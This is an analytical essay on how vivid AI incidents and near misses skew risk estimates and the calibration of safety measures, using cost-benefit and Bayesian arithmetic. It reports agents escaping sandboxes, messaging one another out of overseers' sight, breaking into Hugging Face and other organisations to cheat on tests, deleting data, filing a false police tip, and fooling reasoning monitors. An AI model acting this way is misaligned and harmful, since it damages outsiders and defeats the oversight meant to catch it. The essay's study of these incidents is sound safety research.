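# How salient failures and near misses distort the calibration of AI safety measures

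## Incidents, near misses and calibrated safety measures

AI safety measures are laws, company policies and technical restrictions meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some limit what a system may do, and others require its developer to test it or report its failures. Nearly all of them cost money, cause delays or prevent the system from doing some useful work. How strict they should be depends partly on how likely the harm is, but when a technology is new, rule-makers may have little evidence beyond a few memorable failures. They can overestimate the danger after a vivid failure, and underestimate it after a long period without incidents or a close call that happened to end well.

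### What counts as an incident

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that come up often here. A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones of its day, or more so. An AI agent is a system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools and taking actions such as creating files or visiting websites. An isolated test environment, or sandbox, limits a system's ability to affect the outside world, for instance by cutting off its internet access, so that people can more easily oversee and control it.

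An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes unauthorized action in the real world. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a clear example, a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An agent that escapes its sandbox and opens files on someone else's server has also caused an incident, even if it damages nothing.

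Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions that databases, international bodies and legislatures use, and found that only some include harm that never materialized. Wei and Heim include it, but the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, does not. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential harm. Laws that require companies to report incidents tend to define them even more narrowly.

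A near miss is an event that could well have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by chance. Suppose an agent tries to erase a hospital's appointment records. If the access controls block the command, as their designers intended, the safeguard has worked, which is mildly good news about it. If the command goes through and the hospital recovers only because a technician happened to copy the records that morning, the event is a near miss. It is also an incident, since nobody authorized the deletion. The two cases are easy to confuse because no patient comes to harm in either.

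Near misses are far more common than disasters, at least in fields where people have counted them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. The proportions may differ for AI, but if they are even roughly similar, most of what there is to learn lies in events that harm no one.

### Salience and the availability heuristic

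Salience is how strongly an event stands out and stays in mind, whatever its weight as evidence. It affects judgment through the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman supported this idea with ten studies in *Availability* (1973) and ended with everyday examples, such as a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they compared seeing a house burn with reading about a fire in the local paper. They thought that seeing the fire probably raises a person's estimate of the danger more, though both are evidence of only one fire.

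The shortcut can also produce complacency. Tversky and Kahneman added that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking if its dangers are hard to conceive of or do not come to mind. Both effects are plausible with AI. When an agent wipes a company's files, people are likely to remember the story because it has a victim. They have no such story for the runs in which agents did nothing wrong, or for a type of failure that has not happened yet.

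### A right belief and a wrong rule

A calibrated belief is a probability that matches how often such events occur. If a forecaster gives many events a 1% chance and about one in a hundred of them happens, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single event is weak evidence about such a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman went further and called the true probability of a unique event unknowable, but held that psychologists can still tell whether a habit of mind raises or lowers the estimate.

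Analysts can roughly estimate the probability of even rare and frightening events. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011), a study of US spending on domestic security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, uses insurance prices to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack. By 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers, who had money at stake, put the yearly chance of an attack on such a property below one in thirty thousand. The real figure may have been higher, because the government was carrying part of the insurers' risk.

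A calibrated measure is a safety measure whose strictness and target fit its cost and the expected harm it prevents. Calibration takes more than accurate probabilities. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring method that the US Department of Homeland Security frequently used to decide which potential targets to protect. Officials gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack and up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. Under this method, a site with the full 80 points that nobody will ever attack scores 80 in total, while a site with 50 points that terrorists are certain to attack scores 70. The first site gets the money even though the probabilities are exactly right, because the method adds the two scores when it should multiply them.

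### What a measure is worth

Mueller and Stewart multiply instead. They take the probability of a successful attack in the absence of the measure, multiply it by the losses from the attack, and multiply again by the share of the risk that the measure removes. The same sum works for a flood or an AI failure. Let p be the yearly probability of harm without the measure, r the proportion by which the measure reduces it, L the loss and C the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth having when

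p × r × L > C

where p × r is simply the fall in the probability of harm.

If a measure cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss by 60%, and the true chance is 1%, the measure lowers it to 0.4% and saves an average of $3 million a year (0.6% of $500 million). Officials who believe after a recent disaster that the chance is 10% will pay up to $30 million a year for the same measure. If they come to believe after some quiet years that the chance is 0.1%, they will drop the measure once it costs more than $300,000 a year.

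| Chance the officials believe | Most they will pay per year | Prices at which they choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $300,000 | $300,000 to $3 million: they reject a measure worth having |
| 1% (the true chance) | $3 million | none |
| 10% | $30 million | $3 million to $30 million: they buy a measure that costs more than it saves |

A distorted belief about risk causes harm only when a safety measure's price falls within a certain range. Officials who mistake a 1% risk for a 10% risk still choose correctly about a measure that costs $1 million, because it is worth adopting at either probability. If the measure costs $20 million, they wrongly adopt it and waste $17 million a year.

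When people can't agree on p, it helps to calculate how large p would have to be for the measure to break even. At a price of $6 million a year, the same measure breaks even when p is 2%. Officials can then debate whether p is above or below 2%, which is easier than debating its exact value.

The test requires a dollar value for deaths and other non-monetary losses. It also treats an average saving of $3 million as worth $3 million to everybody, although a company that a $500 million loss would bankrupt may sensibly pay more, as people do when they buy insurance. The method is hardest to apply in extreme cases. Some critics hold that it breaks down when the loss is enormous and the probability tiny; Mueller and Stewart reply that the method is sound but people have difficulty using the result. They are right about the arithmetic, but the difficulty is serious. Their upper figure for the loss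 from a sizeable nuclear explosion in a city is $5 trillion. Cutting that risk by 60% is worth $3 million a year if the annual chance of an explosion is one in a million and $300 million a year if it is one in ten thousand, and experience offers little help in choosing between those probabilities. The most severe AI scenarios raise the same difficulty.

The test does rule out ignoring p. The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. In the example, that means setting p at 100% and paying up to $300 million a year. Schneier notes that such thinking can support either side of a question, since a nuclear plant might melt down and a country without one might run short of power.

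### Four ways a response can fail

Measured against this benchmark, a response to an incident can be too strict, too weak, misdirected or badly timed.

An over-reaction is a response that is stricter than the evidence and the costs justify. It may well make people safer, as its defenders will usually say, but the gain must also be worth the money. Mueller and Stewart point out that even a single guard at the entrance of one building makes a country safer by some microscopic amount. The same test applies to each increase in strictness. Tightening the measure in the example so that it removes 70% of the risk instead of 60% is worth $500,000 a year at the true chance of 1%. Officials who believe the chance is 10% will pay up to $5 million a year for that increase.

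An under-reaction is a response weaker than the evidence and the costs justify. It can result from too low an estimate of p or of L. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates of people who managed land on flood plains. Recent floods seemed to limit the size of loss that these managers thought worth their concern. If the worst loss that officials can picture is $50 million, they will value the measure in the example at $300,000, the same as if they had put the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Officials who clearly remember a moderate disaster can therefore still under-react.

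A misdirected response is reasonable in size but addresses the details of the last incident instead of the main source of risk. The error is in r, because a measure can be very effective against one route to harm and useless against another. After September 11, airlines hardened their cockpit doors. A former deputy secretary of homeland security later argued that terrorists had responded by moving on to shoe bombs, and Mueller and Stewart object that the doors were only ever a defense against hijacking, not bombs. The doors may still be worth buying, but their value depends on how much of the total danger comes from hijackers.

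Suppose that a fifth of the risk in the example comes from stolen passwords and the rest from faulty software updates, and that the last incident involved a stolen password. A rule that ends password theft is worth $1 million a year, while one that halves the risk from updates is worth $2 million. People focused on the last incident are unlikely to propose the rule about updates.

An otherwise sound measure can be badly timed. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" when they must decide about a new technology before strong evidence exists. Acting early risks ineffective or unnecessary rules, and waiting risks serious harm that safeguards could have prevented. Suppose the measure in the example costs $1 million a year. At a 1% chance, its expected net benefit is $2 million a year, so officials who wait five years for better evidence give up $10 million on average.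 A measure can also stay in place after the danger has shrunk. If the chance falls to 0.1%, keeping the measure loses $700,000 a year.

### When a strong reaction is the right one

A strong reaction to a vivid event is not necessarily an error. Tversky and Kahneman regarded availability, or ease of recall, as a valid clue to frequency, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It can mislead because other things also make events easy to recall. A first failure of its kind can also be evidence that a danger is larger than people had supposed, in which case they should revise their estimate and perhaps their rules. The alarm people feel and the money they spend can't by themselves show whether they overreacted; someone has to estimate what the response was worth and compare it with the cost.

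The comparison should also use what people had reason to believe when they acted. Mueller and Stewart, severe critics of American security spending, call the haste of the first years after September 11 understandable. Intelligence estimates at the time put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives inside the country, and Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over the following years. Officials who accepted those forecasts and spent only what they justified would have been applying a defensible rule to a badly mistaken belief. Mueller and Stewart object more to what followed. Nearly ten years on, by their count, the added cost of domestic security had passed a trillion dollars, and an extensive search of the Department of Homeland Security's documents found only one published reference to a numerical estimate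 of risk reduction.

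## How AI incidents come to light and get counted

A rule-maker who wants to estimate the yearly probability of an AI failure will usually start from the recorded incidents, which are always fewer than the incidents that occurred. Somebody has to notice an incident and recognize that an AI system caused it. Then whoever knows about it has to tell outsiders, journalists have to decide to cover it, and the keepers of a database have to enter it. Some incidents are lost at every step, and dull ones are probably lost more often than vivid ones.

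Suppose that AI agents complete a million runs in a year, where a run is one attempt at one task, and that one run in 10,000 contains an incident. That makes 100 incidents. If developers detect 20 of them and publish half of those, and a database picks up six of the ten that they publish, the database grows by six entries. The next year the agents behave exactly as before, but developers install better monitoring and detect 80 incidents instead of 20. At the same rates of publication and entry, the database now grows by 24. Anyone who treats the entries as a measure of danger will conclude that AI has become four times as dangerous. In general,

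entries = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share published × share recorded

Only the second factor on the right describes how the systems behave. Outsiders see the total on the left and can usually only guess at the factors on the right.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

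People at OpenAI detected part of the problem weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the knowledge did not reach those who could have acted on it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run started leaving one another messages on an internal server on May 12. By the end of the month, an internal team had seen some of this activity and had also seen that the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. The managers who handled an outage of the same server in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

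Hugging Face went public first, announcing on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

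OpenAI kept investigating, and in a July 28 update it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. Its staff began on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 runs in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, which the company made public a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.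 (Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test setup and later put more weight on the models' own reasoning.)

The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company and were counted as one incident. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. All three incidents might have stayed unknown if the agents at OpenAI had left Hugging Face alone.

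On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a case of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Here the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, which was their standard practice at the time.

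Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January. Its staff found the incident in August while collecting transcripts (logs of individual runs) for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate the incidents. It was in a set of transcripts that the review had overlooked, from runs that also had internet access.

Anthropic reported on September 9 that it had then run a much broader search, scanning about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

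A closer look also changed the description of a known incident. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, Claude had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The wide search is fairly good evidence that those 481 million transcripts contain no fifth incident as bad as the first four, but it isn't conclusive, because an AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the AI it reviews. When Anthropic tested a set of new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, it found they would have missed the incident that worried it most, because Claude's insistence that it was in a simulation convinced them too. The wide search did catch that incident, but a case with an equally convincing transcript and no known victim would be harder to find.

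### The disclosures of September and October

By September, outsiders were also searching. The Next Web article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cited researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites the company had not disclosed. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track and disclose such behavior, along with six reports on the previous six months.

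A week later the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that in June OpenAI's agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agents had not opened anyone's medical records. The government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. OpenAI admitted it should have given notice sooner, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

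On September 25, OpenAI announced that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The agents had also read data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI expected its review to take months, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

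The largest number came a day later, when the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model took or attempted steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some incidents came from real use and some from tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most were not known to have done any harm.

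Anthropic followed on October 9 with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted the new cases into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade a limit in one of Claude's own tools

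Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

One of the forms that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and several other things, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The police said that the tip was dated July 18 and that they had flagged it as spam and never passed it on for investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes them calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

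Claude models had also filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the department had processed none of them by the time reviewers found them.

Anthropic withheld the organizations' names from the October report. The Philadelphia police came forward, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, attributes the number of visa applications to the New York Times. Press coverage of the report was predictably selective. Stan, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes all put the false tip in their headlines, but none of those headlines mentions that Claude had run commands on other people's servers, which is arguably more serious. A murder tip makes a better story, and a reader who remembers one thing from the report will probably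 remember that.

### Why a longer list need not mean more danger

These numbers count different things, and they come from very different amounts of exposure, meaning the number of runs, hours or uses in which an incident could have happened.

| Reported by | Count | What it covers | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 3 incidents in 6 runs | Break-ins at outside organizations | 141,006 test runs |
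| Anthropic, on the UK tests | 9 runs | Unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders | 43 test runs |
| Anthropic, September | 4 incidents in 7 runs | Break-ins at outside organizations | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
| Mills | Tens of thousands of incidents | Any problematic step, including failed attempts | Unknown; hundreds of thousands of runs or more |

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The British testers' nine in 43 is about one in five, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. The British testers gave one model a hacking exercise with the internet switched on, while Anthropic's total covered several models and every run in which access seemed possible. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's figure was wrong or that the British testers had a far more dangerous model. Because each rate applies only to the conditions that produced it, someone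 who runs an office assistant built on Claude can't use either one as the chance that it will attack a stranger's server.

The September search is an even clearer case. It raised the number of known incidents from three to four, while the number of affected runs per transcript searched fell from one in 23,500 to about one in 69 million. A journalist could truthfully have reported that known incidents were up by a third or that the rate was down by more than 99.9%. The count rose because Anthropic looked in more places, and the rate fell because most of those places were unlikely to contain an incident of this kind. Neither change was due to the models' behavior, since the fourth incident dated from January.

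The first total, 141,006 runs, was also uncertain. It counted the runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, but the batch it found in August showed that it had been wrong about some of the runs it left out. Developers who aren't certain which of their tests had a live connection can't state their exposure exactly.

The Axios figure's main omission is exposure, the number of runs in which the incidents arose. If 20,000 incidents arose in 500,000 runs, for example, models misbehaved in 4% of them, which would be alarming. If the number of runs was instead as large as the number of transcripts Anthropic searched, the rate was about 0.004%. Mills does note that even a small percentage of hundreds of thousands of runs can produce tens of thousands of incidents. The article also gives one actual rate: Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs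 in one test. But Anthropic built the task so that a model could only solve it by escaping, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Even when the exposure is known, someone has to decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face is conventionally counted as one, although hundreds of agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Anthropic counted four runs as one incident because they hit the same company. By that rule, the 20 visa applications might also be one incident, since they all went to the same department, though a critic could fairly count 20. Two honest analysts with the same logs could reach counts that differ by a factor of ten or more.

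Searching harder also tends to lower the average severity of the cases found. On its running page of disclosures, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still ranked the July break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified. Anthropic's later finds were no worse than its first, and its October finds were much milder. The companies were grading their own failures, so these rankings deserve some caution, but they fit what one would expect if severe incidents are easier to find and mild ones are far more numerous.

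A rising count can still reflect a real increase, and agents may well have misbehaved more often over the course of 2026. OpenAI measured increasing rates of unauthorized communication between agents during one of the training runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where it knew both the number of cases and the number of runs. To find out whether behavior is getting worse, developers need to apply the same search to a fixed kind of run at regular intervals and publish how many runs they searched.

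### The price of looking

The Next Web pointed out that legal duties to report begin when a company knows of an incident, and that few other developers could have afforded Anthropic's search. Even Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. A developer that doesn't search has little to report, so its record will seem cleaner to a casual reader than that of a competitor that searched thoroughly.

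Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft disclosure scheme from an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Members of the scheme, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would agree to report cases in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Such a scheme could raise the share of known incidents that other people hear about, but it would do less for detection, because members can report only what they have noticed.

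### How the databases collect cases

Three collections show how incidents are recorded after disclosure. The oldest, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article. Editors check it and file all the articles about one event under a single number. The database now holds well over a thousand incidents, from fatal crashes of self-driving cars to fraud using faked voices.

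The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards is more automated. Software gathers news stories, groups those that seem to concern the same event and labels the event as an incident or a hazard. The process is fast and covers many countries, but the grouping can go wrong. The entry for the summer's events, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combines separate cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to its AI-generated summary, models from all three companies escaped controlled environments and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". Only OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. The separate cases therefore count as one event, and the summary misleads readers about what Anthropic's and Meta's models did.

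Both collections depend heavily on the press, which covers well-known companies more than obscure ones, and events with a victim or a strange detail more than quiet malfunctions. Coverage of one incident also leads to coverage of similar ones. Before July 2026 few editors would have run a story about a test agent that filled in a web form, but by October several outlets had. A database built from those stories will show a surge in incidents after the Hugging Face affair, partly because editors became more interested in them.

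The press also distorts timing. The first of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January and became public in September. The Australian breach happened in June and became public in late September, and the first visa application happened in May and became public in October. A chart of incidents by publication date would put all three in the autumn, and a reader might conclude that AI agents had suddenly gone out of control just as governments were debating what to do about them.

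News reports cover the worst AI incidents more completely than lesser ones. If an AI system caused a disaster with many deaths, journalists would almost certainly report it, though they might take a while to learn that AI was involved. They miss many smaller harms, and they learn of near misses almost entirely from people inside the organization who speak up.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* avoids some of these problems by using more technical sources. It covers events in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and it listed 44 cases as of June 2026. METR scores each case separately for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. The list includes some cases from tests that harmed nobody, but it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

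METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the catalogue comes from one company's publications, but this isn't evidence that Claude models misbehave more than others, because a developer that publishes nothing about its models' misconduct adds no public cases.

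The cases from METR's own tests are a selection too. METR had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it included only the ones that seemed most interesting. That is a sensible way to illustrate what agents can do, but it means the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat.

METR also reports that no agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is reassuring only about those 44, because an agent that did erase its traces would be the least likely to end up in a catalogue. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

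### Harms that leave no incident to report

Some harms would go uncounted even if every developer searched its logs and published the results, because they involve no single event that stands out.

Many AI failures spread their harm across people who don't know they were affected. Suppose employers use an AI system to screen a million job applications, and it wrongly rejects 1% of them. That is 10,000 people, each of whom receives an ordinary rejection letter and has no reason to suspect the software. An agent that deletes one company's files may be in the news within days, even if the total loss is far smaller.

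Other harms develop slowly. If doctors who rely on AI to read scans gradually get worse at reading them unaided, the harm has no specific date. A database entry needs a date and a description of what happened, and a journalist needs much the same. The loss of skill may become visible only when the system fails and the doctors have to work without it, and then people will probably blame the failure rather than the loss of skill.

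Private harms have a clear victim and sometimes a clear date, but few people know of them. When someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot, the only record may be a conversation that the user never shows anyone and the company never reads. A firm whose AI agent has leaked customer data or ruined a set of accounts may prefer to repair the damage quietly, particularly if the law doesn't require it to disclose what happened.

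Better monitoring of individual runs will do little to reveal the diffuse and slow cases, since each run may look normal. Investigators have to compare large groups, as epidemiologists do when a drug slightly raises the risk of a common disease. Epidemiologists can estimate how many extra patients fell ill, but they usually can't tell which patients the drug harmed.

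## How much one incident should change an estimate of risk

An analyst who has an accurate count of incidents and knows the corresponding exposure must still decide how much one more incident should change an estimate of risk. That depends largely on how much the analyst knew beforehand.

Statisticians work out how much one incident should change an estimate of risk with Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. A hypothesis becomes more probable relative to the others in proportion to how likely it made the evidence. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If 40% of the flips land heads, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 40% gains the most. A fair coin is still quite plausible after 20 such flips, but not after 400.

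### One failure, two observers

For rare incidents in a large number of runs, the theorem comes down to simple addition. The observer first expresses an opinion as if it were past experience, worth *a* incidents in *b* runs, which makes the expected rate *a*/*b*. If the next *t* runs contain *k* incidents, the new expected rate is

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

This is the gamma-Poisson rule. The Poisson distribution describes how many incidents to expect when they happen independently at a steady rate, and the gamma distribution describes the observer's uncertainty about that rate. Larger values of *a* and *b* represent a firmer opinion, and neither has to be a whole number.

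Suppose two observers both expect one incident per 100,000 runs, the first based on little evidence and the second based on long experience with similar systems. Then one incident occurs in 10,000 runs.

| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion beforehand | 0.5 incidents in 50,000 runs | 20 incidents in 2,000,000 runs |
| Expected rate per 100,000 runs | 1 | 1 |
| After one incident in 10,000 runs | 2.5 | 1.04 |
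| If there had been no incident | 0.83 | 0.995 |

The new runs alone give an estimated rate of 10 per 100,000. The first observer gives this estimate a sixth of the weight, and the second gives it about half a percent. Both weights are right given what each observer knew beforehand. Since the value of a safety measure is proportional to the probability of harm, the first observer should now be willing to pay two and a half times as much for one. The second should pay only about 4% more, so more than doubling the budget would be an over-reaction.

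The rule also shows how the estimates should fall after the incident. If the next 90,000 runs pass without another, both observers' estimates will return to exactly one per 100,000, because they will have seen one incident in 100,000 runs, the rate they originally expected.

People who disagree about an incident often disagree about which observer they resemble. The second observer's figures are exactly 40 times the first's, so someone with records of two million runs of older models should react like the first observer if they think an old run is only a fortieth as informative as a new one. If they think the old runs are fully relevant, they should hardly react at all, like the second observer. The disagreement is about how similar the old and new systems are, and evidence on that would do more to settle it than going over the incident again.

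### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review of its hacking tests found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2. If the true rate were 0.4, the chance of three or more break-ins would be about 2.5%, as would the chance of three or fewer if the rate were 6.2. Starting again from an estimate of one per 100,000, the first observer would raise it to 1.8 on this evidence, and the second to 1.07.

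That interval is already wide, with an upper bound about 14 times its lower bound, and it accounts only for chance. It depends on the assumptions that the runs were independent, that they all carried the same risk, and that the review missed nothing. The last assumption proved false when the fourth incident turned up in August.

The runs were not independent either. All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. Anthropic says that in the exercise behind four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. An analyst who counted those four runs separately would get six incidents, a rate of 4.3 and an interval of about 1.6 to 9.3. That interval is proportionally much narrower, but the extra precision is false because four of the six resulted from one unlucky choice of name.

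The 141,006 runs also did not all carry the same risk. Suppose only 10,000 of them used an environment with the connection left open. The rate would be 30 per 100,000 in those runs and zero in the rest. The average of 2.1 per 100,000 would describe neither group, and closing the connection would matter far more than anything a developer could learn from the average.

The four incidents also involved four different Claude models, so the total mixes their behavior. Anthropic later recreated the problem in a test, using an exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time. These figures are uncertain too, because the models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.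 But if the figures are roughly right, a rate based on Mythos 5 would be a poor estimate for the newer models.

Copies of one model share their faults, which may be the most serious problem with treating AI runs like car journeys. If a particular situation brings out a weakness in one copy, every other copy has the same weakness, whereas one driver's bad habit doesn't spread to every other driver.

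Suppose that one exercise in 10,000 triggers a fault, and that the model then does harm 80% of the time. A developer that runs 10,000 different exercises once each can expect about 0.8 incidents on average. One that runs ten exercises 1,000 times each has the same average, but it will almost certainly see no incidents, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of about 800. If it sees none, its 10,000 runs are little more evidence of safety than running each of the ten exercises once without incident. Developers do repeat exercises, so the number of distinct situations they have tested may be better evidence of safety than the number of runs.

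An incident can also change the estimated loss without changing the estimated probability. Anthropic concluded that its break-ins were not a new kind of misalignment, since it had seen milder forms of the same behavior before, but that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. That change raises L in the cost-benefit test but would not appear in an estimate of the rate alone.

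### How to score a near miss

Counting only disasters ignores most of the evidence. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also use near misses, estimating the probability that an event that did no harm would have damaged the reactor's core.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two kinds of event. In the first, a plant suffers an upset, such as losing its outside electricity supply, and analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that upset and whatever else was broken at the time. In the second, safety equipment is out of order but no upset occurs, and analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, up to one year.

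| Label | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 (higher for upsets at some plants) |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

Most events that nuclear plants report are not classed as accident precursors. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a fault that had no event report.

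On August 10, 2020, a violent windstorm hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators kept the safety systems running for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, but operators bypassed it, and nobody turned out to be in danger.

NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) scored the storm with a computer model of the plant that holds a failure probability for each important pump, valve, generator and human action. The analysts treated the loss of outside power as certain, marked the clogged strainer and a fire pump under maintenance as failed, and left most other equipment at its usual failure probability. The two generators had run throughout, but the analysts still counted the chance that they could have failed, so that good luck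 would not lower the estimate of risk.

The result was 8 in 10,000, with a 5% to 95% range of 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. In the most likely path to core damage, which made up about 35% of the total, both generators would fail, then two cooling systems would fail, and operators would be unable to restore power within 30 minutes. Without credit for the plant's portable backup equipment, the score would have been about ten times as high. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gave a preliminary score of 1 in 1,000, exactly at the threshold for a significant precursor. The final score fell just below that threshold, but the uncertainty is so large that the difference between the two labels means little.

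A plant can also come close to disaster without any upset. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The leak had probably gone on for six to eight years. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) assessed the damaged lid together with two other faults at the plant, which were debris that could have blocked the emergency cooling water and pumps that the debris could have wrecked. With a sound lid, each of those two faults would have raised the risk by only a few chances in a million. Together with the damaged lid, they raised it by 6 in 1,000. Scoring each fault separately and adding up the results would have understated the danger.

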